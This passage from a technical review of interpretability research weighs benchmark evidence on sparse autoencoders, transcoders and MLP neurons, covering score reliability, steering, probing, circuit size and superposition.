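RAVEL's score is the average of two others, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. The average has a standard deviation of only 0.001, which makes RAVEL look like the most precise test. The two component scores have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, so if their errors were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. The actual figure is much smaller because when one score rises, the other falls by almost the same amount. For a researcher who mainly cares whether edits succeed, the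 first score is more useful, and its smallest reliable difference is 0.075.

Suppose SAE A scores 0.800 on the 113-dataset probing test and SAE B scores 0.805. The standard error of the difference is √2 × 0.002, or 0.0028, so the gap of 0.005 is 1.77 standard errors, short of the required 2.78. Two equally good SAEs would show a gap at least this large about 15% of the time, so the researcher can't tell which is better.

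Testing each SAE three times and averaging the scores would lower the threshold to about 0.0045, and testing five times would lower it to about 0.003. If the gap stayed at 0.005, the researcher could then conclude that B scores higher than A on this test. To show that B's design is better, the researcher would also need to train several SAEs of each design, because training either design again from another seed could give a different score.

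### Scores that fall during training

Chanin also trained four SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them repeatedly during training. Reconstruction, sparse probing, description and RAVEL scores improved with training. TPP improved in all four SAEs when ten or fewer latents were removed, but got worse in all four when 50 or more were removed. SCR with ten latents removed, its standard setting, fell in both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. With 50 or more removed, SCR fell in all four SAEs.

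Chanin concludes that these scores can't be measuring quality. That is a reasonable presumption, but longer training could make an SAE worse in some respects, for example by spreading a concept over more latents, so that removing a fixed number of them has less effect. To settle this, we need SAEs whose quality we know.

Chanin therefore trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic data of *SynthSAEBench* and adapted three tests to that data. The rank correlations below show whether SAEs that recovered the true features better also scored better on these tests. As before, MCC measures how well an SAE recovered the features' directions, and F1 measures how well it recovered when they fire.

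| Test | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing for one feature, k = 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing for one feature, k = 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | −0.42 |

With 500 latents removed, SCR tends to give lower scores to better SAEs. Even with ten removed, it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Sparse probing did best, but it can't distinguish good SAEs from excellent ones. At k = 16, almost every SAE detected individual features with over 99% accuracy, although their MCCs varied widely.

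The evidence against TPP is more mixed. With 500 latents removed, TPP scores fall during training but rise with MCC on synthetic data. Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across other versions of the synthetic data, but each figure comes from only five trained SAEs. A rank correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5, so much of that range could be chance. Chanin's advice to avoid both tests is still sound, because their results can change direction with the number of latents removed and nobody has a good reason to prefer a particular number.

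### Telling similar SAEs apart

Papers on SAE design often compare close variants. To imitate such a comparison, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, using three seeds for each, and scored them at nine points during training. The variance of each score comes from differences between variants, differences between seeds, and fluctuation during training.

The variant explained more than 20% of the variance in only 7 of 34 measures. Pure noise would exceed that level less than once in a thousand trials. Four of these seven measure reconstruction or the share of latents that are alive. The other three are RAVEL and the 113-dataset probing test with k = 1 and k = 5.

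On nine of the 34 measures, the best variant was different for each of the three seeds. That is fewer than the 13 or so expected if the best variant were random on every measure. A measure that doesn't separate the variants may also be correct, if they are equally good in that respect. But if a paper trains each variant only once and names a best one on such a measure, its result may be due only to the seed.

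The ranking of SAEs also depends on the choice of measure. When Chanin compared very different SAEs, the average rank correlation between measures was 0.44. For the close variants it was 0.08, so the ranking on one measure was almost useless for predicting the ranking on another.

### Probing with few, unbalanced or wrong labels

A precise benchmark can rank SAEs without showing that any of them beats a simpler method. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. Five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, used Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of each text. The SAE classifier instead used the 16 or 128 latents whose activations differed most between the two classes.

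Each classifier's score was its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

With so many methods and datasets, an SAE will sometimes score best by luck. The researchers therefore tried every available method, kept the one that did best on validation data and scored it on the test data. They did this with and without SAE classifiers to see whether adding them raised the test score.

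| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of using SAEs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Up to 1,024 balanced training examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks; average score slightly lower |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No average gain |
| Imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted data | Eight test sets altered, for example by translation | Often worse than logistic regression |

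The selection procedure needs trustworthy validation data, so for wrong labels and shifted data the researchers compared one SAE classifier directly with logistic regression.

A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 at detecting that phrase in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French, where it didn't fire on the phrase at all. The latent was good at detecting some English words, but its description implied that it detected the concept.

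Apparent advantages for SAEs also depended on weak baselines. SAE classifiers using only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. The share rose to 19.6% when the SAE classifiers could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, but fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use the whole text.

These results are weaker evidence about whether the latents are real features. An SAE computes its code from the activation, so the code can't contain more information about a concept than the activation does. With plenty of labels, a classifier on the activation should do at least as well as one on the code, even if the SAE has found the true features. The results with few labels are stronger evidence against SAEs, because the right concepts should make a good classifier easier to find. But Kantamneni and colleagues accept that true features might help only a little even with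 few labels.

### Steering toward a concept

Steering means changing a model's activations, usually by adding a direction, to change the text it produces. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting 500 concepts and steering toward them in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from published labels of SAE latents, so each one already had a latent.

The simplest supervised baseline, difference in means, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. To evaluate steering, a language model gave each response separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any of them is 0.

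| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The SAE scores poorly on detection mostly because of how its latent is chosen. Choosing the latent with labeled examples closes about 90% of the gap to difference in means. Wu and colleagues accept that poor automatic labels are partly responsible. Word counts also score high, which suggests that vocabulary alone was enough for much of the detection task, so a high score is weak evidence that a feature represents an abstract concept.

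A direction that detects a concept well may still be poor at steering a model to produce it. The linear classifier detected concepts almost as well as any method but steered worse than the SAE, and choosing an SAE latent that detected concepts better didn't improve steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. They labeled latents using the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept those that best matched a tag. On several of the forums, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as the LoRA baseline from *AxBench*, but not as well as prompting.

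This shows that some SAE latents steer well. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most 50 well-matched pairs of latents and tags from each forum, so we can't conclude that a typical latent steers well or that an SAE has a good latent for whatever concept a user needs. Another limitation is that the LoRA score comes from different concepts. Prompting did better on the new concepts than on the old ones, so the new ones may have been easier for every method.

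### Locating a step in the computation

A stricter intervention starts with a hypothesis about what the model computes. For example, suppose a multiple-choice question says that a box is brown and lists "brown" as option D, while a second version lists it as option B. If certain features encode the position of the correct answer, copying their values from a run on the second version into a run on the first should change the model's answer from D to B.

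*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) applied tests of this kind to multiple-choice questions, arithmetic and a task about who receives an object in a sentence. The best method was distributed alignment search, which uses training examples to find a subspace that behaves like the hypothesized variable. SAE latents did no better than the unprocessed coordinates of the activation.

The SAE did worse than a supervised method, which is unsurprising because SAE training doesn't use information about which variable the researcher will test. Its tie with plain coordinates is a bigger problem, because if SAE latents were the variables the model computes with, they should be easier to use in this test than coordinates that nobody trained to be meaningful.

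Later in 2025, researchers entered new methods in a competition based on the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial gains from methods with nonlinear transformations. One possible explanation is that the models store some variables in a form that no single direction captures. Another is that more flexible methods can fit more interventions even if the models don't store variables that way. The gains alone don't show which explanation is right.

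### One vector, four behaviors

Successful steering does not prove that a direction represents a concept. A vector that makes a model's responses negative when added, for example, may not be the model's feature for negativity. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes a single vector that steers a language model toward four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, when added at four different strengths.

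The hypothesis in Hewitt's title is that features are directions, an idea familiar from Elhage and colleagues. In a common version, a larger multiple of a direction means more of the same concept, and adding two directions combines their concepts. The four-task vector violates the first part. To test the second, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer toward a different task but whose sum steers toward an unrelated third task.

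Adding a vector moves the activation to a new point, and later layers respond nonlinearly to that point, so adding the same vector at four strengths can produce four different behaviors. A researcher who tested only the strength that produces negative text would see a clear effect and give the vector a label that is wrong at the other three strengths.

In the steering benchmarks, researchers search for a good steering strength. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept and chose the best using half of the instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20. This is a fair way to measure how useful a latent is for steering, but it doesn't show whether the latent has the same meaning at every strength.

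Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so the result shows that such vectors can exist, but not how often SAE latents behave like them. Critics could object that the vectors are unnatural. Hewitt replies that there is no good reason to call SAE directions or differences in means more natural, since vectors trained directly for steering work better, and challenges critics to define naturalness so that it excludes the counterexamples. A definition could count only the strengths that a latent reaches on ordinary text, but it is unclear whether this would exclude every such vector.

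Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be used linearly. To show that a latent is one of them, a researcher could check that its effect grows steadily with its strength over the normal range, that removing it weakens the same behavior, and that it keeps its effect when combined with other latents. One successful intervention shows only that a particular change to the activation produced a particular behavior.

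### Discovering concepts that nobody has named

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that the negative results come from tasks in which the researcher names the concept in advance. Someone who wants to detect mentions of dogs can collect examples and train a classifier, but someone who wants to know what makes people click on headlines doesn't yet know which concept to train a classifier for. An SAE can supply thousands of candidate concepts, and the researcher can check which of them predict clicks.

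The paper cites successes of this kind, such as finding concepts that predict a congressional speaker's party, or concepts that a language model represents while adding numbers. It also notes that results on known concepts are improving, so the distinction describes where SAEs have the clearest advantage, but they could be useful elsewhere too.

This is a good explanation of why SAEs can lose to classifiers and still be worth using. It doesn't show that they are the best tool for discovery, which requires comparing them with other discovery tools. Kantamneni and colleagues came close to making that comparison. An SAE latent led them to suspect that many sentences in a well-known grammar dataset were mislabeled, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. Another latent revealed that the AI-written texts in a second dataset tended to end in a period and the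 human-written ones in a space. But they then found that ordinary logistic regression could reveal both problems.

They looked at logistic regression only after using the SAE to find the problems, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to SAEs. A better experiment would be to plant flaws in several datasets, give one group of researchers an SAE and another group simpler tools, and count how many flaws each group finds in the same time.

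Only some discoveries made with a latent depend on it being a real feature. Suppose a latent labeled "surprise" predicts which headlines people click on. A researcher can ask people to mark the surprising headlines in a new collection, then test whether those marks predict clicks, without using the SAE. If they do, the finding about headlines holds even if the latent was a mixture of features and another training run would never learn it.

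A claim about how a language model adds numbers is different because it is about the model itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that SAE features are not unique, so they don't establish which mechanism the model uses. A researcher could use an SAE to form a helpful hypothesis about the addition, but would still have to show that the model computes with the SAE's features.

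## Comparing neurons, sparse autoencoders and other methods on equal terms

It is always an open question whether a network computes with the latents of a learned dictionary. Neurons don't have this problem, because the architecture applies its nonlinearity to each one separately. But Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) found the neuron "not to be a natural unit for human understanding", and much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Since November 2025, several groups have argued that neurons are easier to interpret than that finding suggests. Their evidence mostly comes from different tests than the evidence for SAEs, so the scores don't show which method is better.

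### What to hold equal

If one method offers 500,000 units and another 15,000, a researcher looking for a unit that matches a concept has 33 times as many candidates in the first. Its best match will probably score higher even if its units are no better on average. At least five things have to be equal before one method deserves to be called more interpretable:

| Hold equal | What goes wrong otherwise | Control |
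| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of units | The larger set has more chances of a lucky match | The same search over equally many random directions |
| Units active per input | The method with more active units keeps more information | A random rotation of the layer, with the same number kept |
| Loss after removing the rest | A tidy code may leave out what the network needs | Keeping equally many units at random |
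| Sampling of units | A filter may leave only the easy ones | The same filter on random directions |
| Description budget | More examples, attempts or words raise the score | A description of some other unit, with the same budget |

The choice of sampling method alone can decide a comparison. Suppose 100 of 1,000 units account for 80% of the total activity, and that 95% of those units have good descriptions but only 50% of the others do. The share of units with good descriptions would be 54.5% in a uniform sample and 86% in a sample weighted by activity. Both figures are correct, but comparing one method's uniform figure with another method's weighted figure would be meaningless.

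The number of candidate descriptions tried per feature also affects the comparison. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses neuron descriptions from an earlier project that generated 20 candidates per neuron and kept the one with the highest score. If all 20 are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05, the winner will score about 0.09 too high on average. An SAE latent with a single, equally good description would score lower by that margin on average. Scoring the winner again on fresh text removes the bias.

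Loss is harder to compare because a small rise can be serious. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, estimated the effect of inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream. The model's predictions usually became as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. As an illustration of this conversion, suppose a model's loss is 2.0, of which 1.7 is unavoidable because text is unpredictable. Suppose also that the remaining 0.3 shrinks in proportion to compute to the power 0.15. A 2.9% rise adds 0.058 to the loss, and

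(0.358 / 0.3)^(1/0.15) ≈ 3.2

so the damaged model performs like one trained with about a third of the compute. The factor depends heavily on the assumed curve, and Neel Nanda replied in the same thread that the right curve is hard to find.

*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* applies the same standard to neurons and learned features. A unit must explain the model's internal activity accurately and stay clear across different texts, and the paper finds that neither kind of unit fully meets both requirements. It then proposes units that meet them better, but those units were designed to meet these requirements, which gives them an advantage in the comparison.

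### Transcoders and the parts that nobody counts

An SAE reconstructs its input activations, whereas a transcoder uses a wide layer with few active latents to predict an MLP's output from its input. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo, Stepan Shabalin and Nora Belrose trained both on the same model and data and found that transcoder latents were significantly more interpretable. Adding a linear shortcut from input to output, which makes a "skip transcoder", lowered the reconstruction error without affecting interpretability.

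Using the same model and data removes two obvious sources of unfairness. However, a transcoder latent fires based on the MLP's input, while a latent in an SAE trained on the MLP's output fires based on that output. The inputs may be easier to describe. Training another SAE on the MLP's input would show how much of the transcoder's advantage comes from where it reads the model's activations.

Neurons are a more natural baseline for transcoders. Like a transcoder latent, a neuron takes the MLP's input and adds a fixed vector to the MLP's output, and together the neurons reproduce that output without error. A transcoder's error is therefore justified only if its latents are fewer or easier to interpret than the neurons. Arora's group object that, in its work on cross-layer transcoders, Anthropic never made the simplest comparison, which is to use the same circuit-tracing method with neurons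 in place of transcoder latents. Anthropic compared the latents only with neurons selected by how strongly they fired.

The shortcut in a skip transcoder carries information but isn't counted as a latent. Other methods have such parts too. Some tests of SAEs add the reconstruction error back into the network as one extra unit, and some tests of neurons leave a whole block of neurons untouched. A method can look very sparse if an uncounted part carries much of the information, so a comparison should either count these parts or remove them from every method.

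### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues, most of them at the research organization Transluce, asked how many units Llama 3.1 8B needs to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They used four sentence templates, with 300 pairs of sentences per template for finding the units and 40 for testing them. The procedure was:

1. Take two sentences that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The parents" and "The parent".
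2. Estimate how much each unit affects the gap between the model's scores for the two verb forms.
3. Keep the k units with the largest effects, which form the circuit, and set all the others to their average values.
4. Measure how much of the gap survives.

If m(M) is the gap in the normal model, m(C) the gap with only the circuit intact, and m(∅) the gap with every unit set to its average,

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

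For gaps of 4.0, 3.7 and 0.4, faithfulness is (3.7 − 0.4)/(4.0 − 0.4), or 0.92. The researchers also did the reverse, averaging only the circuit and checking that the gap disappeared.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse than SAE latents. Arora and colleagues trace this to two choices. The first was to treat the coordinates of the MLP's output vector as neurons, although that vector has no preferred axes. Using the MLP's hidden units instead gave circuits about 100 times smaller. The output coordinates serve as a control because they come from the same block as the hidden units but lack preferred axes.

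The second choice was the method for estimating effects. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages gradients over several steps between two inputs and can be noisy in deep models. With it, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. A newer method called RelP replaces each nonlinearity with a linear approximation for the input at hand and needs one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results, matching the SAEs. Applying RelP to the SAEs as well improved their results only slightly on MLP outputs and not at all on the residual stream.

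The remaining differences mostly favored the SAEs. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, while one SAE per layer, each eight times as wide as the residual stream, gives about 1,049,000 latents in total. The SAE circuits could also include the reconstruction error as a unit. The result is therefore good evidence that neurons can match these SAEs at locating a behavior.

This result is much weaker evidence that 200 neurons explain how the model handles a sentence, because setting the other neurons to their averages preserves everything the sentences in a template have in common. The circuit has to carry only the difference between singular and plural. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, the researchers also had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%. They acknowledge that such circuits are still too large to interpret easily.

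In a second experiment, they asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons by tracing and picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched the groups Anthropic researchers had found with transcoders in another model. Changing a group's strength changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states.

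The match is less striking than it sounds, because the researchers kept only 9% of the neurons and chose them for their descriptions. They had also manually excluded 12 neurons from all their circuits. It would help to know whether the same selection from 257 SAE latents, or from 257 random directions, produces equally neat groups. A test of one "say a capital" neuron is more convincing because it covered all 50 questions about state capitals. For most of the questions, changing that neuron's strength switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

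### Ninety percent of neuron poles

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, makes a broader claim. Modern language models mostly use gated MLPs, in which each neuron takes two readings of the input, g and u, and multiplies them:

h = SiLU(g) · u

SiLU passes a large positive g almost unchanged and maps a large negative one to nearly zero. The neuron then adds h times a fixed vector w to the residual stream. Since u can have either sign, the neuron can push strongly along w or against it. Cammarata treats these two signs, or poles, as separate units.

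From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, though many also respond to a few related things. Another 7% combine two related functions, and researchers don't yet understand the other 2–4%. In 2023, OpenAI found only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

The models, the tools and the definition of success all changed between the 2023 and 2026 results, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure how much cleaner neurons have become. Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately also changes the result. A neuron that responds positively to one subject and negatively to an unrelated one would count as a single mixed neuron but as two clean poles. Counting poles is fair when comparing neurons with SAE latents, which cannot be negative, provided the researcher also counts each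 neuron as two units. Applying the 2026 tools to GPT-2 XL, or the 2023 measure to Qwen, would show which change mattered most.

Cammarata acknowledges that the number depends on the neuron's depth, on what counts as "one thing", and above all on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. In small samples that Cammarata studied more closely, looking at strong activations, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures. Judgments about SAE latents also depend on the cutoff, as the "Arabic script" latent showed, so a comparison is fair only if both methods use the same cutoff.

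The tools can also make neurons look worse than they are. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions, but it was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. The auditing tool didn't reveal this because it used only earlier text.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what the essay calls recursive generalization. One neuron detected "iy", then grew during training to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Researchers can check whether the later meanings grew out of the earlier ones by examining saved copies of the model from different stages of training, but whether the neuron has one job or three depends on how they define a job. Even a neuron with a sensible history may be hard to predict for someone who sees only the final result.

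The essay's best argument against superposition comes from an image network, InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same. If neurons had mixed unrelated things because there were too few of them, these changes shouldn't have worked. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the neurons in small ones covered broader categories, such as all cars, instead of unrelated things.

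These percentages depend on judgments of what is interpretable. Cammarata's figures would be much more convincing if they came from a blind rating, like that of Bricken and colleagues, of neurons and random directions mixed together.

### Removing 92% of the expert neurons

The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the claim on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of this model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The researchers kept the most strongly activated neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by only 2.9%.

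Each layer also has a shared expert that processes every token, and the researchers left it untouched. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reports how the share changes with what counts:

| Neurons counted | Share kept at a 2.9% rise in loss |
| --- | --- |
| Those in the chosen experts (320 of 4,096) | 7.8% |
| The same, plus a shared expert kept whole | about 18% |
| The same neurons, ranked all together | 12% |

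The 12% figure is the fairest of the three because it counts every part of the MLP that runs on the token, and it is still low. Including the experts that the router didn't choose would make the share far lower, but those neurons don't run on that token.

A random rotation is a useful baseline for judging sparsity. If you rotate any vector of 4,096 numbers at random, its new coordinates look like draws from a Gaussian, and the largest 320 of them (7.8%) carry about 38% of its squared length, whatever the network has learned. Neurons are special to the extent that keeping 320 of them does less damage than keeping 320 rotated coordinates. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute, and the sparsity figure needs a similar control.

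For that analysis, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones it affects, then grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one with overwhelmingly more causal effect than the rest. The number of modes depends on the grouping rule, and weighting modes by their effect makes rare ones nearly disappear. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Ignoring such a mode is reasonable when explaining average behavior but risky when looking for rare behavior.

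Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. To test the descriptions, a judge model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. As with SAE latents, random text contains few near misses, so this result is weak evidence of whether a description is too broad. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions therefore capture something that drives the neurons, though they could leave out other causes.

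The third test is the most informative because it checks a neuron's description against the neuron's effect on the network, which a detection score cannot do. The researchers removed a neuron, replaced it with activations simulated from its description, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The result covers only strong activations, though Tigges and colleagues also find that neurons exert most of their influence in the top and bottom 3% of their range. A comparison with SAEs would have to use the same agents and the same number of experiments on SAE latents.

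### A smaller share but a larger number

Tigges's sparsity figures come from a single model, so inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the study found how many neurons per token it had to keep for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. It also fell with size in the three other families of dense models (those without experts). But the number of neurons rose in all four:

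| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. Judging from these two models, the number of neurons needed grows roughly as the total to the power 0.84. Larger models therefore need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them, so whether they count as sparser depends on which measure is used. The number matters more to someone who wants to read an explanation, and 286,000 neurons per token is far too many to read.

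However, a fixed 2.9% rise in loss corresponds to different shares of training compute in different models. Under the scaling curve assumed earlier, the allowed rise for a small model with a loss of 3.0 is 0.087, equivalent to losing 35% of its training compute. For a large model with a loss of 2.0, the allowed rise is only 0.058, but this is equivalent to losing about 69% of its compute. The large model's count would be even higher if the budgets were equal in compute, and lower if they were equal in absolute loss.

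The figure of 286,000 also doesn't contradict the 200 neurons of Arora and colleagues. They kept enough neurons to preserve one grammatical distinction, while inneratom-ai kept enough to preserve nearly everything the model predicts. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 4,600 neurons per layer on this test, while SAEs often have an L0 below 100. This difference doesn't establish an advantage for SAEs, because Bushnaq's estimate suggests that many of them would exceed the 2.9% limit with just one layer replaced. A fair test would replace every MLP's output with an SAE's reconstruction and raise L0 until the loss met the same limit.

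### Neurons that the router makes look selective

Mixture-of-experts models raise another problem, because a neuron in an expert receives input only from tokens that the router sends to that expert. Suppose a neuron responds to any place name, but its expert receives mostly tokens about the United States. Its strongest activations will then be on a few American places, and it will look more selective than it is.

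To test for this, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with K-means instead of the router in two such models. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, so sorting the tokens accounted for much of their apparent cleanness. This check has not yet been run on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the result might differ.

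*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee) reports, using sparse probing, that neurons in experts are consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, and that the gap widens when the router chooses fewer experts. The router's sorting of tokens could also contribute to this gap, so the comparison would be stronger if the dense neurons were also evaluated only on groups of similar tokens.

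How much this matters depends on the claim. A neuron in an expert never receives tokens routed to other experts, so its description can be perfectly accurate when the model runs. But that description covers the router and the neuron together, so it isn't evidence that training makes individual neurons interpretable on their own.

### Unrelated inputs, one output

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The prompts are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Its automated description, which covers only when it fires, doesn't mention the name.

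By this standard, neurons rarely appear polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with earlier findings that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, because a neuron can do so and still have a single meaning by its output, as the "John" neuron does.

The result is still relevant to superposition. A neuron adds a multiple of the same vector each time it fires. If a neuron were used for two unrelated features, that vector would probably need a component for each, and the neuron would add both even when only one feature was present. Other neurons would then have to cancel the unwanted component. Such mixtures were rarely found, which counts against this arrangement.

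The measurement depends on the J-lens, a tool that estimates which concepts a vector inside the model represents. It measures how small changes at one layer affect later computation, averaged over many positions in text. According to Anthropic, some positions contribute so much noise that they corrupt the average, and an improved version, the J++ lens, mostly discards them. A noisy reading could hide a second concept. Repeating the count with random vectors in place of neuron outputs would show whether the method can detect mixtures of concepts.

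In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) also work with neurons' weights, but they assume that neurons need untangling. They observe that neurons with one coherent meaning have high kurtosis (a few tokens stand out strongly) when their weights are projected onto the model's vocabulary. Their method, ROTATE, searches for rotations of a neuron's weights that increase kurtosis, without running the model on any text. This search will find some high-kurtosis directions even in random weights, so random weights are the natural control.

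In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful. They chose neurons using each neuron's description, strongest examples and J-lens readings, without training on labeled data. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

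In *AxBench*, SAE latents chosen by their published labels showed a similar gap, detecting concepts much less well than simple methods that used labeled examples. The two results come from different concepts and models, so we can't use them to rank neurons against SAEs. A fair comparison would require the same agent to choose from equal numbers of neurons and latents, using the same kind of description for both.

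Neurons have a practical advantage when a model changes. Researchers can directly compare the same neuron before and after fine-tuning, while an SAE trained on the original model may fit the fine-tuned one badly. Shone and Dunlap used such comparisons to help an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models.

### Where superposition should occur

If neurons are mostly clean, it may seem that networks don't use superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that it exists in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons, at least in well-trained models near full capacity. She gives four reasons:

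1. Superposition everywhere would create too much interference.
2. The residual stream needs compression much more.
3. Correcting the errors would probably cost more than it gained.
4. A method that splits a model's weights into simple parts finds fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons.

Neuron counts in Llama 3.1 8B support the second reason. The model's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and about 459,000 neurons in 32 layers write to it. That is 112 neurons per dimension, so their output vectors cannot all be perpendicular to each other. A single MLP has 14,336 neurons, only 3.5 times the width of the stream.

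The fourth reason relies on work by Bushnaq, Braun, Linsefors and colleagues (2026). According to Goodfire, the method looks for simple subcomponents of the weights, such that only a small fraction of them account for the network's behavior on any input. The number of subcomponents it finds depends on the method's settings, so it is subject to the same doubts as the width of a dictionary. If the method merged two functions into one subcomponent, the count would be too low.

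In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) found that a small artificial network mixes its inputs through a noisy residual stream rather than computing in superposition. The network had seemed to compute in superposition because it appeared to calculate 100 functions with 50 neurons. The finding removes one apparent counterexample to Linsefors's view, but it doesn't show that large models never compute in superposition.

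An August 2026 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread still treats neurons as polysemantic units that dictionary learning should split, but it agrees with Linsefors about the residual stream. Even perfect features would have to interact through a space with few dimensions, which would create "interference weights", connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior.

Language models seem to know more facts than they have neurons, which is an obvious objection to Linsefors. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest an answer: facts could be combinations of concepts, as when "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin". They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that those neurons generally represent related concepts. With three of 100 neurons active at a time, 161,700 combinations are possible, even if each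 neuron has only one meaning.

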